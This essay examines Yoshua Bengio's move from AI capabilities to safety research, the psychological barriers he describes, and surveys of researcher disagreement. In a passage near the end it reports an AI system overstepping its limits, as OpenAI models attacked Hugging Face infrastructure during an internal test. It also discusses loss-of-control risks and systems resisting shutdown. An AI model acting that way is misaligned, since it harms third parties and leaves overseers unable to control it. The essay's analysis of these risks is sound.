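# Yoshua Bengio on the psychological barriers to moving from AI capabilities to safety research

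## Bengio's work before 2023 and what changed his mind

Yoshua Bengio (born 1964) is a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. In deep learning, a neural network, a large web of simple computing units loosely modelled on brain cells, learns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Bengio began his research career in 1986. David Remnick recalled on The New Yorker Radio Hour that most scientists in those years thought neural networks would never really work.

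In 2003 Bengio showed that a neural network could learn the patterns of human language by predicting the next word. According to a 2023 profile in Time, this work laid the foundation for modern large language models. He later helped develop attention, a technique that lets a network give most weight to the parts of its input that matter for the task. Attention led to the transformer, the design ChatGPT uses. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. He founded Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and in 2025 launched LawZero, a non-profit AI safety organisation.

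Bengio spent most of that career on capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. Safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, by misuse or by acting against human intentions. Misuse is possible because AI is dual-use, meaning that people can use the same tool for good or harm. A model that helps a chemist find a drug, for example, may help someone else find a poison. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests, and it can happen without anyone intending harm. Before 2023 Bengio gave some thought to misuse and very little to loss of control.

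### What he believed before 2023

Bengio gives the fullest account of his earlier thinking in his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote it after he had changed his mind, so hindsight may colour it, but older interviews support most of it.

For most of his career, Bengio saw his work as pure science, pursuing the hypothesis that a few simple principles, comparable to the laws of physics, explain intelligence. The results fell so far short of human abilities that he did not think about dual use. In the 2010s, when industry took up deep learning, he began to consider its effects on society. He worked on applications in drug discovery and climate change. He also started discussions with colleagues in the social sciences and humanities that led to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI (2017–2018),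 and from 2020 to 2022 he led the responsible AI working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. The harms he considered were discrimination and lethal autonomous weapons, and he expected regulation and bans to deal with them.

Bengio was not worried about catastrophe, mainly because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. The systems in his lab were so much less competent than people that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to gain large benefits from AI long before it became dangerous. He also thought that AI so far in the future would probably work quite differently from current methods, so nobody could yet design safety mechanisms for it. These arguments were common among AI researchers, and Bengio noted in 2023 that they still were. They all depend on the same estimate of when human-level AI will arrive, so when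 he later changed that estimate, he lost much of his reason for confidence.

The estimate was reasonable for a specialist in the mid-2010s. In a January 2016 interview, MIT Technology Review presented Bengio as a counterweight to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who had warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. V_V (2016) excerpted the interview in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Asked whether an AI might rewrite itself into ever more intelligent versions, Bengio answered that machines did improve themselves, "but very, very slowly, and in very specialized ways". He said that people had to label pedestrians and roads in huge numbers of images to teach a car to see, and that no animal learns like that. "We're missing something big," he said. He thought people ought to discuss the risks of AI, but he worried less about "computers taking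 over the world" than about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs.

His worries were much the same three years later. Common Dreams' *Pioneer in Field Warns Dangers Posed by Artificial Intelligence 'Very Real'* (2019) reported on an interview with the journal *Nature* in which he named killer drones and surveillance by authoritarian governments. He was concerned with who would use AI and for what. By his own account, he never considered whether some knowledge might be too dangerous to publish.

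Bengio had heard the case for worrying about AI before he changed his mind. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that superhuman AI could endanger humanity if it did not behave as people intended and they failed to keep control of it. Bengio read and evaluated the book before publication. He understood the argument and became more aware of the risk, but he still believed that AI research was on a good course overall and that the existential question belonged to a distant future. David Krueger, a doctoral student in his lab, had also been pressing him in person for years. In a comment under V_V's post, Krueger wrote that he had spoken with Bengio about the issue several times and that Bengio "has moved on this issue". Bengio now attributes his inaction to wanting to feel good about his work.

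One remark from 2019 makes Bengio sound more dismissive than the rest of the record does. In an April 2026 interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, the host, Rob Wiblin, recalled that Bengio had told *The New York Times* that worries about loss of control were "completely delusional and fantastical". Bengio replied that he had not said those words. Wiblin then corrected the wording to "ridiculous" and said it might have applied only to the Terminator scenario, in which machines make war on humanity. Bengio thought that was right. He said that a story with time travel and humanoid robots was ridiculous and did not reflect the actual risk. But he added that the main reason for such statements was that he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger lay far in the future. Whatever the newspaper remark referred to, Bengio concedes that he was dismissing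 loss of control at the time, and for the reasons his 2023 essay describes.

### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and a shorter timeline

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures, and found that it gave incoherent answers in unusual cases. This suggested to him that it was still far from having system 2 abilities, the slow, deliberate, step-by-step reasoning that psychologists contrast with fast intuition (system 1). He had been trying to give neural networks such abilities for almost a decade.

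Within a month or two, Bengio was increasingly impressed. The best systems had mostly mastered language. He thought they were essentially passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and he had not expected that. ChatGPT still invented facts and contradicted itself, but it could usually produce "the appearance of reasoning".

GPT-4, the more capable model OpenAI released in March 2023, also troubled Bengio. It was visibly better at system 2 tasks, yet he thought it likely that the design had not fundamentally changed. OpenAI had probably just used more computing power and trained the model for longer, or on more or better data. Bengio had argued in his papers that system 2 abilities would require ingredients that existing networks lacked, but part of the gap now seemed to be closing without them.

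Bengio had also spent more than two years on a new way of training large networks that might close the remaining gap to human-level AI. Together with the jump in reasoning between two models, this work left his old estimate of "decades to centuries" with little support. Companies were already supplying more computing power and data, and if those were not enough, his own lab might develop what was missing. He changed his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. This was an expert's judgement, and he offered no calculation to support it. The jump in reasoning does not show that the trend will continue to human level, and the training method may fail.

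The 2023 forecast covers roughly 2028 to 2043, with a 10% chance of an earlier or later date. Time reported that Hinton had separately reached the same range, and defined the milestone as AI that outperforms humans at all tasks. Bengio's later statements on timing have been looser. In Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years* (January 2026), he described possibilities ranging from AI that could perform most human tasks within five years, which falls inside his earlier range, to slower progress because the technology hits limits that nobody has yet seen.

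The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, gave a period of ten years for the risk of extinction, not for the arrival of human-level AI. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* traced the interview behind it to *The Wall Street Journal* of October 2025. When Wiblin asked Bengio in April 2026 for a probability of catastrophe, he declined to give one because there are no scientific data from which to calculate it. His tone has sharpened nonetheless, and by September 2026 he was telling the news agency AFP that humanity is "losing control" of the technology, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026).

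### Why human-level AI would not stop there

A shorter timeline is more alarming if AI will surpass human abilities, because a machine that only matched them might be just another capable colleague. Bengio's reason for expecting superhuman AI came from a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023. Hinton argued that AI systems will end up superhuman even if they use only the principles behind human intelligence, because they run on hardware better suited to the purpose. Digital computers calculate exactly and exchange information very quickly. Bengio gives the rate of human speech as 39 bits per second. An ordinary office network carries a billion, about 25 million times as much. Many computers can therefore learn in parallel and share what they have learned almost at once, while a person has to teach a skill to share it.

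The comparison is in bits, which don't measure how much understanding is shared. Faster sharing also helps only where a lack of knowledge is holding back progress, not where someone has to wait months for the result of an experiment. "Automatically" is therefore a strong word for Bengio to use about the step from human-level to superhuman AI. But the argument needs only a large advantage in learning speed, which is hard to dispute.

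In the spring of 2023, a program called AutoGPT showed how easily anyone could turn a chatbot into an agent, an AI system that chooses actions to reach goals, and let it act on the internet. Bengio began to read more of the safety literature and concluded from it that nobody yet knew how to build an AI agent that people could reliably control, which he regards as the decisive point. He did not want to believe this, and he told 80,000 Hours that he hoped for a while that somebody would have a reassuring answer and talked to people who thought all would be well. The conversations helped him understand the arguments better but did not persuade him.

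The conclusion that a method is missing is weaker than a prediction of disaster, but it removed what was left of Bengio's earlier position. He had once excused the lack of safety methods by arguing that nobody knew what human-level AI would look like. By 2023, it seemed that human-level AI might well resemble systems companies were already selling, and the safety methods were still missing.

### The open letter and the word "lost"

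Bengio made his change of mind public before he had worked all of this out. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act. Bengio's name is first among the prominent signatories, directly above Russell's. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* dates his signature to 29 March. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

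In a blog post, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio explained why he had signed the letter. He wrote that he probably would not have done so a year earlier, and that the unexpected acceleration in AI development had changed his opinion. His reasons were mostly about misuse: disinformation, and the concentration of power in a few people, companies or countries. He said it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He thought researchers should study systems that turn harmful against their makers' wishes, but he called that a longer-term and less predictable risk. He also distanced himself from "long-termism", the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. He had only slim hopes that the companies would slow down.

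In March 2023, loss of control was still a secondary concern for Bengio. His essay from later that year mentions his closer reading of safety research only after his decision to sign the letter, and Hinton's Cambridge talk came two months after the letter. By the end of May he had gone further and signed a second statement, from the Center for AI Safety, which urged the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a global priority.

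That same week the BBC interviewed him. Its headline of 31 May, as Bengio quotes it, was "AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work." He objects that he never said this to the BBC or anyone else. He writes that he called the situation "challenging, emotionally speaking, for people who are inside", above all for someone who has built a career and an identity on bringing something good to society. Pringle (2023), in *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*, a *Fortune* report on the same interview, quotes almost the same words, followed by "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going".

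Bengio's own quotation stops before that sentence. According to *Fortune*, he did use the word "lost", but the quoted remarks do not apply it to his life's work. The headline made that link, and others repeated it. *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*, an item in the newsletter The Batch, reported that AI's potential for misuse had left him "lost" and questioning the value of his life's work. His denial is accurate for the headline as a whole, but not for the word "lost". He also does not deny the doubt behind it. He says he was changing his mind about "something very personal", which was whether racing to close the gap between current AI and human-level intelligence was consistent with his values.

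## The psychological barriers he describes

Bengio had avoided that question for years, and he has since tried to explain how. In his August 2023 essay, he asks why leading AI researchers, who are mostly rational people with similar humanist values, disagree so strongly about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. He suspects that psychology explains part of the disagreement, and he uses himself as the main example. He added to this account in later interviews and in an open letter of October 2026. Across these sources, he describes six barriers that can keep a researcher who has heard the warnings from acting on them.

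### From identity to company self-image

The barrier Bengio mentions most often is identity. Most researchers want to see themselves as good people doing useful work, and that belief motivates them. A warning that the work may end in catastrophe threatens this view of themselves, and Bengio thinks the natural response is to dismiss it. In TIME's September 2023 profile, *Yoshua Bengio*, he compared his own discovery of the danger to learning, after a life of acting well, that he had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". He needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. In 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that he had looked away because he wanted to feel good about his work, not because of money. His career supports the point about money, since he stayed at a university when industry offered higher salaries and more computing power.

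People can more easily avoid thinking about a danger that seems far off. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, an interview recorded in autumn 2023, Bengio recalled thinking "this was so far away that, well, what could we do?" A popular version of this argument is that nobody could have written airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023) includes it among the objections, and his answer begins "I used to think exactly like this". He replies that people proposed controls on atomic power in the 1910s without knowing what form the technology would take. In a sequel, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he adds that laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place, so a distant danger may still call for work now. People also feel less about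 distant dangers, and Bengio compares AI with climate change, where people look outside, see no disaster, and go back to their immediate worries.

Bengio also knew that other people were working on the problem, which he thought was good, and he was "quite content to continue" his own research on reasoning. Scientists often divide labour this way, and it works if enough people take up the other work. Bengio's rough guess to Obsolete was that about 0.1% of machine learning researchers used to pay attention to existential risk, and perhaps 5% did by late 2023. If his own research succeeded, it would also leave those few people less time. He is harsher about this belief in the open letter, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (Bengio, 2026). He writes there that he used to tell himself others would "necessarily find fixes" before it was too late, though nothing he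 has described from those years justified that certainty.

Researchers who do feel worried may look for a reassuring argument, and they can usually find one. Bengio says that people who want to feel comfortable listen to the reassuring voices, both among other people and among the competing voices in their own heads. The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the classic account of this habit in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). People who want to reach a particular conclusion search their memory for beliefs that support it and choose rules of inference that favour it. But they cannot believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that seems reasonable to them.

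Bengio told Obsolete that if someone had asked him five or ten years earlier whether machines smarter than people would be dangerous, he might have answered, "we'll just build them so that they will do what we want". He only began to see how hard that would be when he read Stuart Russell's book in 2019. He started looking for failures in ChatGPT at once, as scientists ordinarily do with a new system, but he had not tested his reassuring assumption about smarter machines in the same way.

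Stating a view publicly makes it harder to give up. Researchers who have said that AI will be fine must admit a mistake in front of others to change course, and Bengio thinks they keep defending the view because they want to feel good about what they said. He gives no example from his own career here, although he had been playing down loss of control in interviews since at least 2016. In the 2023 essay he urges colleagues not to become "a staunch advocate of a single view", and he counts himself among those who have taken strong positions. People who have raised the alarm face the same pressure. Bengio has signed open letters and testified before the US Senate, so he too would have to admit a mistake publicly if he decided he had exaggerated the danger.

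Companies can protect their self-image much as individuals do. In Goldman's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, a *Fortune* interview from January 2026, Bengio said he had spoken with leaders across the major AI labs and that many shared his concerns. But he added that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do anything positive with AI. Competition pushes them to build more powerful systems and to see their work and their organisations as inherently beneficial. He thinks this bias is mostly unconscious, so he does not accuse their staff of lying. Uncertainty makes the bias easier to sustain. Bengio wrote in 2024 that when nobody can say how large a risk is, a group of developers can easily convince themselves that they will find a good enough solution.

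Bengio draws largely on his own experience, but his account of companies relies on conversations with their leaders. That makes it weaker evidence about motives, because a company that really could do more good at the frontier would describe itself the same way.

### Understanding an argument and acting on it

A researcher can understand the case for worry and still do nothing. Bengio first came across the idea of existential risk from AI about a decade before he changed his mind. When he read Russell's book in 2019, he followed the argument intellectually but says he "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally for me and my own career". He signed the open letter about four years later. He now thinks the public and politicians also need to understand the risk "at a gut level". He points to the start of the pandemic, when governments changed what they were doing very quickly because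 people took the threat seriously.

Bengio has also given a less psychological explanation for the delay. He told Obsolete that the book had shown him how hard it would be to make AI safe, and that when his timeline changed, "one plus one equals two". On this account, he didn't have both reasons for concern until his timeline changed in early 2023, and he acted within months.

Both explanations can be true, but the missing premise does not fully explain why Bengio carried on with his research as before. In 2019 his forecast was decades to centuries, but even a modest chance that it was wrong would have justified some attention to safety. The wish to feel good about his work could have kept him from examining a belief that suited him.

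### How his wording changed

In August 2023 Bengio described his earlier attitude gently, saying he had been "somehow looking the other way" and had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore the dual-use nature of his science. He wrote about human nature in general and asked people on both sides of the debate to watch for confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits one's beliefs) and self-serving bias. He thought biases were probably still affecting his own thinking.

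By January 2026 he was using a more technical name for it. "Psychologists call it motivated cognition," he told Goldman. He said that "we don't even allow certain thoughts to arise" if they threaten our idea of who we are. This claim is stronger than the one in his essay, where the researcher has the painful thought and then brushes it aside. It fits his earlier admission that the possibility of dangerous knowledge "never even crossed my mind".

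Bengio opens his letter of October 2026 by admitting that he minimised the arguments of colleagues who warned that they were building something unsafe, because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. "I fell into the trap of motivated reasoning," he writes, and he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. When ChatGPT came out, "the cognitive dissonance became too much".

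Leon Festinger introduced that last term in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). Two beliefs are dissonant when one implies the opposite of the other. Holding both is uncomfortable, and the discomfort drives people to change a belief, change their behaviour or add a belief that reconciles the two. Smokers who learn that smoking is harmful may quit or question the research. Bengio had used the term more loosely in *Yoshua Bengio*, a July 2024 interview with TIME. He said that humans are "very good at cognitive dissonance", meaning that they can live with inconsistent beliefs when this helps them reach their goals or save face. In the letter he uses it for the discomfort itself, as Festinger did, and applies it to his own case.

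Festinger's theory also suggests why the change came when it did. Bengio believed that his work was good and, at least after 2019, that superhuman AI might be dangerous. The belief that such AI was far away let him hold both views. Once he stopped believing that, he had to find another excuse or change his work.

The main change in Bengio's account between 2023 and 2026 is that he blames himself more. He first described his earlier view mostly as a mistake about the future, but later as a belief he held because he needed it. He now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened earlier. He had already told Obsolete in autumn 2023 that he "didn't really want to look in places that were not comfortable", so he did not invent this motive for the letter. But he cites no new facts about his earlier self, and he wrote the letter to persuade other researchers,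 who may find a frank confession more convincing than a careful one.

### What overcame the barriers

Bengio thinks it took emotion, and not just better arguments, to change his mind. He told 80,000 Hours of a Buddhist idea that reason is usually too weak to defeat an emotion that leads people astray, so they need a second emotion to oppose it. In his case this was love for his children. After ChatGPT he felt he could not live with himself if he carried on and did nothing. He already knew that neural networks were hard to control, but love made ignoring the danger more painful than facing it. Even so, he admits that on some days he wished he could brush the thoughts aside. He doesn't know why this works for some people and not for others, and plenty of researchers who love their children have stayed in capabilities research.

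At the start of the June 2023 FAQ, Bengio says he wants to clarify the arguments first for himself, "because I would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He wrote it as a dialogue, which grew to 23 questions from someone who sees no need for concern. One question is whether an AI clever enough to understand human values would therefore be safe. Bengio replies that a machine may understand what people want without doing it. Another is whether people could just unplug a dangerous system. He answers that software is easy to copy, and that people who had come to depend on the system might resist turning it off.

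He concedes that current AI lacks fundamental pieces and that researchers who solve one problem often discover another. But the exercise left him "even more convinced" that society should prepare for all the possibilities, because experts disagree so much about which will come true.

Bengio wrote both sides of the FAQ, so its sceptic never responds to his answers. Real sceptics did, and by July 2024 he had debated the subject many times with his friend Yann LeCun. In the sequel he published that month, Bengio asks for "very strong evidence" before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. This means judging reassuring arguments more strictly than alarming ones, the reverse of the imbalance he had found in himself. He argues that false reassurance could do far more harm than a false alarm, which would waste money and time. That is a good reason to take precautions, but it does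 not make the alarming arguments more likely to be true.

The anxiety remained until he decided to act on it. Bengio says this decision "saved" him, and that trying to solve the problem lifts much of the burden of thinking about it, even without any guarantee of success. In 2023 he told TIME that he could not bring the risks to zero, but that reducing the probability of bad outcomes by a factor of ten would be worth doing. He advises others to return to feeling good about their actions by choosing ones that help a little. The need that had kept him in capabilities research now supports his work on safety. It could bias him there too, since he has a new reason to believe his work is valuable.

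### Humility and two kinds of caution

Bengio's remedy for bias on both sides is humility, which he gives a mathematical meaning. A common way to train a machine learning model is to look for the single explanation that makes the observed data most probable. Models trained this way on the same data can make wildly different predictions about situations the data do not cover. Bengio compares them to researchers who each commit to one view of the future. The Bayesian alternative is to keep every view consistent with facts and logic, weight each by its credibility, and average their predictions.

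Suppose two equally credible views put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and 20%. The average is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%. Someone who accepts this average can't claim that doom is certain or dismiss the danger as science fiction. Even if the more worried view deserves only a tenth of the weight, the average is 2.9%, almost three times the optimist's figure. The method doesn't determine how much weight each view deserves, so a partisan can still get the answer they want by saying the other side isn't credible.

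Bengio had proposed a way to put such averaging into practice in his FAQ. He asks experts for the probabilities of four statements:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately give it a catastrophic goal.
- C: if A is true, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
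- D: if A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. To use invented numbers again, an expert who answers 50%, 20%, 20% and 90% gets a risk of 1.8%. A colleague who gives the same answers but puts the defences at only 50% gets 9%. Bengio would average the results over many experts instead of choosing one expert's estimate. The two colleagues can also see from the calculation that they disagree only about the defences.

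Averaging can give a researcher a degree of belief, but the researcher still has to decide what to do. Here Bengio borrows AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe's point that caution means different things in scientific inquiry and in decision-making. He illustrates it with the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who considered in 1939 whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. In Bengio's telling, Fermi put the chance at 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to plan as though the reaction would work and prepare for the consequences.

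Fermi and Szilard could agree on the 10% and still disagree about what was conservative, because Fermi did not want to claim something that would probably turn out to be false, while Szilard wanted to be prepared in case it was true. Szilard's worry proved justified in 1942, when Fermi led the team that produced the first controlled chain reaction. That outcome makes the story more persuasive than it should be, since nine out of ten precautions against dangers of that probability would turn out to be unnecessary. Szilard's policy makes sense only when the tenth case is bad enough to justify preparing for all ten, which is what Bengio believes about AI.

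Bengio concludes that scientists should avoid claims they cannot support, but that as decision-makers they should take precautions before the evidence is complete. Choosing a research topic is one such decision. Before 2023, he applied Fermi's kind of caution to that choice and continued capabilities research because nobody had shown that the danger was near.

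## How far psychology explains why researchers stay or switch

In his 2026 interview with Bengio for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin objected that both sides can use psychology to explain away the other's beliefs as wishful thinking. Bengio says that AI developers want to feel good about their work, while critics say that people like Bengio and Wiblin have read too much science fiction or want to believe that their safety work is important. Wiblin finds this "very frustrating and not persuasive" when people say it about him, so he doesn't expect to persuade others that way either. He is still tempted by such explanations, and had admitted a few minutes earlier to feeling that the people creating the problem are deluding themselves "almost quite consciously".

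Bengio agreed. He said that people who want precaution have to take the arguments against it "one by one". He said this is a lot of work and not very effective, but is part of being honest. He said they need the humility to accept that "maybe you and I are wrong", and that he hopes they are wrong. He still thinks the uncertainty calls for precaution.

Bengio's wish to feel good may explain why he avoided the evidence for so long. But other researchers may have examined the same evidence and reached a different conclusion.

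### Disagreement on the merits

Bengio's friend Yann LeCun, the best-known example, believes the probability of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) breaks down an argument LeCun made on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024. He expects people to have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and expects those assistants to block such attacks as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also argues that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history, and that advances in AI will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage. He concludes that gradual development will keep the risks manageable.

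Koçak and colleagues compare LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people can recover from failures. Bengio would also question the assistant in LeCun's argument, because it protects its owner only if it reliably acts in the owner's interest, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

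Each side could cite an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then took steps to pause training while they investigated this and similar incidents. LeCun could call this a failure followed by countermeasures. Bengio could reply that the models did something nobody had asked for, and that a more capable system might leave people no chance to respond.

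Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree with Bengio for other reasons in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, so they are not reassuring themselves that the technology is far off. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

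Their argument about slow adoption is weaker for some harms, since an AI agent can break into a company's computers even if the company has not adopted it. But they also call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and resilience would help against such attacks too. A researcher who agrees with them might work on institutions instead of technical safety, and that choice would not need a psychological explanation.

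### What a motive proves

A motive for holding a belief does not show that the belief is false. A drug company wants its drug to work, but the drug may still work, and doctors find out by looking at the trials.

A motive affects how much someone's opinion counts as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher at an AI company would call its systems safe 90% of the time if they were safe and 80% of the time if they were not. A listener who initially thought the systems were 50% likely to be safe should raise that probability only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, after hearing the researcher call them safe. The researcher's statement is very weak evidence of safety, but it is not evidence of danger. The same reasoning applies to a safety researcher who would warn of danger whether or not the systems were safe.

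An opinion deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. When Bengio warned about AI in 2023, he was questioning his own life's work and had little to gain. His warnings today also support the organisation he runs, so they deserve somewhat less weight.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Field surveyed AI experts to find out why they disagree. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and said how well they knew various technical terms.

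The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. Another group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. The first group knew less about safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. (The abstract gives a different figure, saying that only 21% had heard of the term.)

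This fits Bengio's complaint to 80,000 Hours that many machine learning researchers "simply haven't even taken the time to read those papers", but it doesn't explain why. They may be avoiding an unwelcome subject, they may be busy, or they may have decided early on that it was not worth their time. People who are already worried also have more reason to learn the vocabulary, and most of Field's safety researchers came from an AI safety fellowship.

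Industry respondents agreed most that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57, against 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. Bengio's account would predict this order, but so would the simpler explanation that worried people avoid industry jobs. The gap between industry and academia could also be due to chance, since at most 18 people from industry answered. There were about ten safety researchers at most, and their published averages fit a group of seven. Because only 10% of those invited responded, the whole sample may also lean towards people with strong views on the subject.

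Two of Field's results are relevant to the difference between recognising a problem and working on it. Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about. If everyone rated both statements, at least 19% must have agreed with both. Bengio held much the same two views in 2019.

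Koçak and colleagues used several language models to extract experts' arguments from Lex Fridman's interviews, and two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired opposing arguments by different speakers and judged that the arguments contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. The disagreements were mainly about forecasts or cause and effect, and rarely about current facts.

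This supports Bengio's observation that his colleagues disagree despite having similar values. But nobody can yet check a forecast about superintelligence, so people's wishes can easily influence what they predict. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do, and they note that people's private reasoning may differ from what they say.

Researchers' estimates of the danger are also not very firm. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, cited by Nolan, the typical respondent put the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. The figure was 10% for such an outcome caused specifically by losing control of AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second figure should be no higher than the first.

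*The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers of AI agents perceive and address risks in their products, found that developers were motivated to deal with problems that threatened a product's success, such as poor performance. They were less motivated when a risk competed with product goals, raised costs or seemed to be someone else's responsibility. This finding is about priorities, though, and a developer may judge a risk accurately and still not address it.

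No published study appears to have measured motivated reasoning among AI researchers. A direct test would give them equally good evidence that AI is dangerous and that it is not, and measure whether they judged the unwelcome evidence more harshly. It would also have to compare researchers whose jobs depend on the answer with those whose jobs do not.

### The limits of Bengio's testimony

Without such a test, the case for Bengio's explanation rests largely on what people report about themselves. Bengio gave his own account afterwards, and he says the motives it describes were mostly unconscious. He also says money was not his reason, but as a tenured and famous scientist he could change direction without risking his livelihood, so his case is little evidence about researchers who can't.

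Bengio told 80,000 Hours that switching is probably easier for people who are already established. He said many of his students generally agree that AI is dangerous, but they worry about their careers and families and want a good salary. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that safety work pays well by any normal standard, and Bengio answered, "But not as much." He finds it odd that students were less anxious ten or fifteen years ago, when salaries were far lower, and he suspects that today's salaries have become a matter of status. But Wiblin has noticed that many people with no financial stake in AI also see no serious problem, so money can't be the whole explanation.

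Shaya Zarkesh, a former research infrastructure lead who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until 2026, gives an account much like Bengio's in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). Zarkesh writes that people whose identities are rooted in altruism find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. Zarkesh had doubts while still at the company, but "didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left". The letter also describes a bias that Bengio does not mention, which is that Anthropic's staff have a reason to think badly of competitors. Anthropic justifies building powerful AI partly by its distrust of those competitors, so the more charitably its staff judge OpenAI, the harder it becomes to defend their own part in the race.

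Zarkesh's letter makes Bengio's explanation more plausible, but Zarkesh, like Bengio, has left and now has a decision to justify. People who examined their motives and decided to stay have less reason to publish their conclusions.

Other people left without having to overcome denial of the danger. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese essay, summarises *New York Magazine*'s interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to the essay, they had known about the risks from the start, and some joined because of them, but they lost trust in the companies and their leaders.

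### Believing in the risk and staying

In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of frontier AI companies warned that AI capabilities might soon outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support international work on technical methods and rules that would allow people to "deliberately pace the frontier". More than 1,300 people signed, according to Nolan. An early copy of the list, in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google.

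The signatories were willing to discuss the danger, but they asked for the means to slow down later and did not promise to slow down themselves. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed too, so for many employees signing meant agreeing with their bosses. Even so, 267 people on the early list chose to remain anonymous. The list also includes recruiters and sales staff, so it is not a count of worried researchers.

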